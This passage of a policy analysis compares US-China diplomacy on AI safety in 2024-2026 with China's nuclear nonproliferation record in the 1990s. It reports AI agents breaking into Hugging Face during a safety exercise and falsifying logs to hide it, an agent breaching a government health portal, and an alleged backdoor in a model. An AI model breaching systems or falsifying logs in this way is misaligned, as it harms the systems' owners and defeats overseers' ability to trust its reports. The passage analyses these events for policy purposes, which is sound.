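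On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged robots would need licences from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that the ministry again mentioned nonproliferation and said that armies could use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Those uses are a plausible reason to require licences, but the United States had restricted foreign-made robots in July, and The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the Chinese measure "tit-for-tat". Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, so foreign buyers have few alternatives.

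In 1995, China accused other states of using nonproliferation as a pretext, and its trading partners could now accuse it of the same. This makes a Chinese export control on AI harder to interpret, because the same licence could restrain a dangerous export or put pressure on a foreign government. A lack of laws and licensing officials limited what China could promise in the early 1990s, but it is no longer much of an obstacle.

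### Open-weight models and supplier restraint

The closest parallel to China's nuclear and missile exports of the 1990s is its release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Many of China's leading AI companies publish their weights, which has won them users around the world. If the United States asked China to hold back some of these models, it would again be asking China to restrict what leaves the country and who receives it.

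Bessent came close to such a request in May 2026. He said, with few details, that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." The concern followed the announcement of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it. Nonproliferation treaties mainly address governments, but Washington and Beijing can share a fear of terrorists and criminals without accusing each other.

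In October China proposed export controls that officials justify in similar terms. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of restricted exports. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson warned that non-state actors could acquire systems able to write and modify malicious code by themselves, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. By ChinaTalk's account, companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if it met any one of three tests:

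- training that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety

The draft would do less to keep models from non-state actors than this rationale suggests. It exempts weights that are already public, and the government promises "automatic licensing" for some exports involving open-source AI. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk sees the controls on the largest models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. It says the catalogue has become "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", since recent additions have mostly been technologies in which China dominates world production.

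The draft gives regulators a point at which they could stop a release. From 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies had to register before exporting, and the form asks about exports made without a contract, which may include publishing weights. Thorbecke's opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. The public consultation closed on 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The consultation may also have encouraged companies to publish large models early, because weights made public before the final rule would be exempt.

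The United States is in an awkward position to ask China for more. The Biden administration introduced an export control on model weights, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, and the November rule formally dropped it. In the 1990s, American negotiators could at least point to controls that their own exporters had to obey.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A reactor stays in one place, where satellites can see it and inspectors can visit. It also needs fuel and spare parts for decades, so the supplier keeps some influence after the sale. China and Algeria could therefore settle the 1991 dispute by letting the IAEA inspect the reactor, even though construction had already begun.

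A model's weights are a computer file, so once a company publishes them, anyone can make a perfect copy, and nobody has a full list of who did. Those copies still work if the company later deletes the file from its website. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it, and can retrain it to remove safety features. Inspectors would have no fixed quantity to count, unlike with uranium. By contrast, a company that offers a model only through its own website can block a customer or withdraw the model.

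The 5,000 ring magnets also stayed in Pakistan after China's pledge of May 1996, but Pakistan could not copy them the way a user can copy model weights. A closer comparison is the blueprint for a uranium conversion plant that China reportedly gave Iran before cancelling the contract. Like model weights, the blueprint was information that China could not take back. But Iran still had to build the plant, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only suitable computers to run it.

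Those computers provide only a little control. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model with 2 trillion parameters fills about 2 terabytes, which a dozen or so of Nvidia's best chips can hold in memory. The November rule restricts access only above the equivalent of about 330 chips, so it could slow the training of China's next large model but would not prevent a criminal group from running a published one.

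China would therefore have to test models for dangerous abilities before release and withhold the weights of any that had them. China could dispute American intelligence about secret sales of missile parts, as it did in 1993. The United States could easily tell if a Chinese company broke a promise not to publish a model's weights, but only once they were already available.

### Whether to bargain with chips

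The best argument for bargaining with chips is that the United States has little else that China wants as much. Computing power is important to China's whole AI industry, so access to chips would concern China's leaders as the export credits did in 1996. China's government can also give orders to the few companies whose models would matter. If the United States keeps its chip controls whatever China does, it gains any delay they cause but gives China no reason to restrain its developers.

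The United States could also bargain without offering its best chips, since its policy already distinguishes between chips that China may buy and chips that it may not. Access to data centres abroad would be a more suitable reward than chips, because the United States could grant it for a limited time and end it if a company published a model it had promised to withhold. The licences in the November rule might allow this, although a company would keep any model it had already trained.

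Opponents can reply that rewarding China with AI chips would worsen the problem the deal is meant to solve. American power reactors were of little use to China in helping Pakistan build a bomb. AI chips would help Chinese companies train more powerful models, which they might publish or supply to the army. Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. On that view, selling chips in exchange for a safety promise would give up a known advantage for an uncertain benefit.

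The 1990s also give some reason for caution about trading chips for Chinese promises on AI. China was worst at keeping the missile promises it had traded for American concessions. A promise made in return for chips might lapse if the next American administration tightened chip controls. The trade could also encourage China to ask for concessions before taking precautions that serve its own interests.

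Keeping chip controls separate from the safety talks avoids that, but does not fully protect the talks. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the November rule would affect the first official dialogue on AI safety, even though chips were a separate issue. Similarly, the embassy bombing stopped the nonproliferation talks in 1999.

A president might also be unable to deliver what he offered. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. After the long delay to the 1985 nuclear agreement, Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt an offer of chips unless Congress had already approved its terms.

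The bargain would be easiest to defend if China promised something specific that the United States could check, such as testing its largest models before release and withholding the weights of any that failed. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as failing. American negotiators in the 1990s could usually start from a promise China had already made or a list other suppliers used, but no such standard exists yet for releasing AI models.

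## Reputation, shared danger and expertise in China's AI policy

China's concern for its reputation influenced its policy in the 1990s partly because other governments could see what it had refused to join, as they could with the NPT in 1991. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so a government that accepts no international limits on its AI companies does not stand out.

The closest equivalents are declarations that impose no duties. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, note that China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed a set of pledges for companies. China lost little by staying out, since the statement did not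 create an organisation with members.

### Reputation with the roles partly reversed

China's government presents itself as a sponsor of global AI rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements to that effect. In October 2023, for example, the foreign ministry supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". China also proposed an organisation for cooperation on AI that month. It has since launched in Shanghai, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) by Xiao Qian, who helps run a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Xiao adds that some people in Washington saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains.

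At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* contrasts this with Xi's request, also in Shenzhen, for more coordination to prevent AI risks.

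Johnston argues that disapproval falls hardest on the last obstacle to something nearly everyone wants. If he is right, the United States now has more to fear from disapproval than China does. China can gain credit for proposing global AI rules with little risk of having to obey them soon. Its offer in the early 1980s to consider joining nuclear arms talks carried similarly little risk, and it changed its conditions when nuclear cuts became likely. We would learn more about China's AI proposals if Washington accepted one.

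The reversal is only partial. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in 2024, and both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in 2026, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

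Trump evidently objects less to a bilateral deal than to rules for everyone. But a bilateral deal makes little use of China's concern for its reputation, because few other countries have a stake in whether China keeps the deal. In the 1990s, China kept its treaty obligations more reliably than its promises to Washington.

Other countries also want something different from China now. In 1996 many states without nuclear weapons wanted China to stop testing. Today many countries benefit from Chinese AI models that anyone can download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. As long as this wins China friends, concern for its reputation gives it a reason to publish powerful models, while the United States might ask it not to.

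That could change if an accident involving a published Chinese model harmed another country's hospitals or power grid. The affected government might protest, as China's Central Asian neighbours did over Chinese nuclear tests.

China is unlikely to accept rules written by a group it does not belong to. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine Pax Silica partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to closed and exclusive groupings. China made the same complaint about the supplier groups in the 1990s, but copied some of their control lists anyway. It has less to copy from the new declaration, which by VOA's account deals with theft, smuggling and economic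 coercion and does not set standards for testing or releasing models.

Other governments may make better use of China's concern for its reputation by pointing out when its conduct conflicts with its own statements. American negotiators did best in the 1990s when they could show that a particular act broke a rule China already accepted. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, so if a Chinese company's AI system escaped its operators' control, American officials could quote him to Beijing. But his phrase is vague, and Chinese officials might interpret it as narrowly as they interpreted the missile guidelines.

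### What Chinese leaders say about losing control of AI

A government that fears an accident has a reason to take precautions even when no other country is checking. Chinese officials have voiced this fear for several years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. On 17 July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control."

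Some Chinese scientists have given stronger warnings. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American research and advocacy group, also chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are a favourable sample.

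The warnings of 2023 came before any official US–China talks on AI, which suggests that American negotiators did not prompt them. The same was true of the Chinese articles of 1988 and 1990 on the dangers of nuclear proliferation. But the NPT mainly restrained other countries, whereas a rule against losing control of AI would restrict China's own companies, as the test ban restricted its weapons laboratories.

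This may be why Chinese officials and state-linked analysts prefer to start with other dangers. Both governments can discuss terrorists, for example, without admitting anything about their own developers. In its account of the September summit, China proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Xiao thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals is the most promising subject for early cooperation, and ranks malfunctions of advanced systems second.

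In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, another Tsinghua researcher, Sun (2026), lists loss of control among the dangers the two countries share, alongside biological risks and deepfakes. Sun hopes they will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. An analyst quoted by China Daily similarly argues for limited cooperation, calling it "responsible self-protection" and comparing it with American and Soviet efforts to reduce nuclear risks.

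### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed anything

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents used OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

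These incidents made a hypothetical danger real, but they do not seem to have changed what Chinese leaders say. Xi gave his Shanghai speech on 17 July. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In November Xi used much the same words as in July, calling for efforts to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

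The incidents probably did more to give officials something specific to discuss. Xiao cites the Hugging Face case as a reason for governments to stay in contact, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a similar break-in would be a likely reason to use the new US–China incident channel. But the United States proposed that channel, so its creation is weak evidence that Beijing changed its mind.

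The agents in both cases ran on an American company's models, and Xiao points out that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agents at Hugging Face. Chinese officials could also draw the convenient conclusion that American laboratories are careless and the world needs Chinese open models, without concluding that Chinese laboratories need new limits.

Mutual suspicion makes that reading more likely. A Chinese government database of software flaws reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each government is treating the other's AI as a threat, so both can become more worried about AI without wanting the same rules.

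### What China already requires at home

Although China's speeches on AI risk are not binding, it has binding rules for its companies. Siddiqui and colleagues mention 2021 regulations on content recommendation algorithms, a later safety standard that requires developers to disclose certain information about their models, and a licensing system for some kinds of AI. China therefore has experience regulating what AI companies may offer.

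The same researchers compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, collected in April 2024. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country told people at home. The two countries' concerns overlapped at least moderately in every major category of risk except privacy. These documents are better evidence of what officials believe than a speech at the United Nations, but the American side of the comparison relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

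China's rules do not yet deal fully with loss of control over AI. The country's cyberspace regulator recently called for companies to monitor how their models behave, test them for safety and protect them against loss of control, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The article adds that the authorities still have to arrange tests of the most advanced models before release. The regulator may have been responding to the incidents of 2026, but it might equally have been extending rules it had been developing for years.

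The regulator and China's economic planning agency have also sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of their best models. Companies are likely to take such a visit seriously, so the government probably has less trouble getting them to obey than it had with exporters in the 1990s. But it lacks an agency that can judge which models are dangerous.

### Experts without authority

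The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from 2025, and its leaders include Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, all prominent scientists who worry about superhuman AI. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes the association as an emerging technical network and finds that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

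The Asia Society, an American organisation, argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who can give companies orders don't know how to test models, and the people who do know have no power over companies. In China, according to Delo, at least four ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI, while many of the best specialists work at research institutes that have no right to see a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

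Most of the arms control specialists of the 1990s worked for the state, which gave them better access to decision-makers than China's AI specialists have. But they learned much of their subject from foreigners, and China's AI specialists don't need to. Chinese companies build models close to the American frontier, and some company heads, such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, have begun to discuss safety in public.

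Expertise inside companies can work against restraint, as it did in the missile industry. An AI developer that tests its own models also has an interest in finding them safe. For AI, China has no clear equivalent of the foreign ministry department that helped review nuclear exports.

American expertise is also less secure than it was in the 1990s. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American companies, but only with their agreement. Delo puts the center's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Asia Society reports that in 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new director after four days, and that officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Chinese testers might struggle to know whom to talk to.

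### Unofficial meetings

Scientists from the two countries do meet outside government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced one statement calling for coordinated action on AI risks. Another, from a meeting in Beijing, proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. Deceiving regulators is close to what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents falsified their logs.

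Other meetings involve more former officials and business people. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese partner in Beijing, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The subjects included semiconductors. In August 2026 Chinese officials and think tanks discussed AI, among other subjects, with an American group that included the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

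These meetings resemble the exchanges that apparently helped win over some of China's nuclear weapons designers. The scientists in the AI dialogues may be just as persuasive, but they most need to persuade company executives and the officials who supervise them.

The AI meetings are also vulnerable to politics, as the weapons laboratories' exchange was. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet directly and suggests holding meetings online or in other countries. Experts may fear that taking part will make it harder for them to travel later.

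The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the Conference on Disarmament, whose long negotiations created permanent jobs for Chinese specialists. A dialogue held once or twice a year around a summit gives ministries much less reason to build a staff.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls them a "setting up the table" meeting that produced no substantive agreement. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although China has had an arms control department since 1997. The Asia Society thinks the channel did not survive the change of American president mainly because generalists ran it on both sides.

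In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the first step in Medeiros's sequence, accepting a principle. It was easy for China to take because no government is likely to say it wants a computer to make that decision. In June 2026 the Asia Society still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

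After Trump met Xi in Busan in 2025, both sides promised further cooperation on AI, but official talks did not resume. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and that China announced this on 19 May. By June the United States had issued no matching statement. The Beijing meeting does not reach the first step, because agreeing to talk does not commit either side to any principle.

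The trade negotiators then took over. Bessent made his September proposal for an alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Fudan University describes the arrangement as practical because the trade teams meet often. However, neither team specialises in testing AI, and a quarrel over tariffs could distract or divide the people responsible for AI safety.

At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical except that Washington's uses "SI". The close match is an improvement on the ring magnet pledge of May 1996, whose English versions differed. But Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI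 tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

The channel could count as the beginning of the second step once it works. China's 1991 commitment to report its larger nuclear exports to the IAEA is a reasonable comparison, since it also required information before restraint. According to sources cited by VOA, the channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials were still relying on direct contact.

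In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help them develop the missing standard for dangerous models. After the meeting, however, Bessent emphasised the agreement on human involvement in military decisions instead.

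No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement. Premier Zhao's 1984 White House toast was firmer in one respect, because it appeared in the Chinese press. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments must still decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A strict definition might hinder China's army, because, according to what Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies.

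The placements in this table are an interpretation, like those in the table of China's nonproliferation commitments.

| Date | Result | What it left open | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official talks, in Geneva | Any agreement | None |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side would show it | 1 |
| May 2026 | Decision to hold a new dialogue | The agenda | None |
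| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | What counts as an incident | 1, or 2 once the channel works |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | A written text and definitions | 1 |

China has also taken something like the fourth and fifth steps on its own. It has domestic AI regulations, and it promotes global rules at the United Nations and through its new organisation. The steps in between, a binding international commitment and evidence that China complies with it, are missing. In the 1990s China usually made promises to other governments before it wrote the regulations. Its AI rules don't carry out any such promise, so it can change them without breaking one.

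Few specialists expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control agreement for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends postponing limits on model releases until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

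The incident channel may depend more on domestic rules than on another summit. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. No US federal law requires such reporting, and Delo says that leading companies in both countries are not providing the information the channel would need. China's foreign ministry also lacked information from companies in the 1996 dispute over ring magnets.
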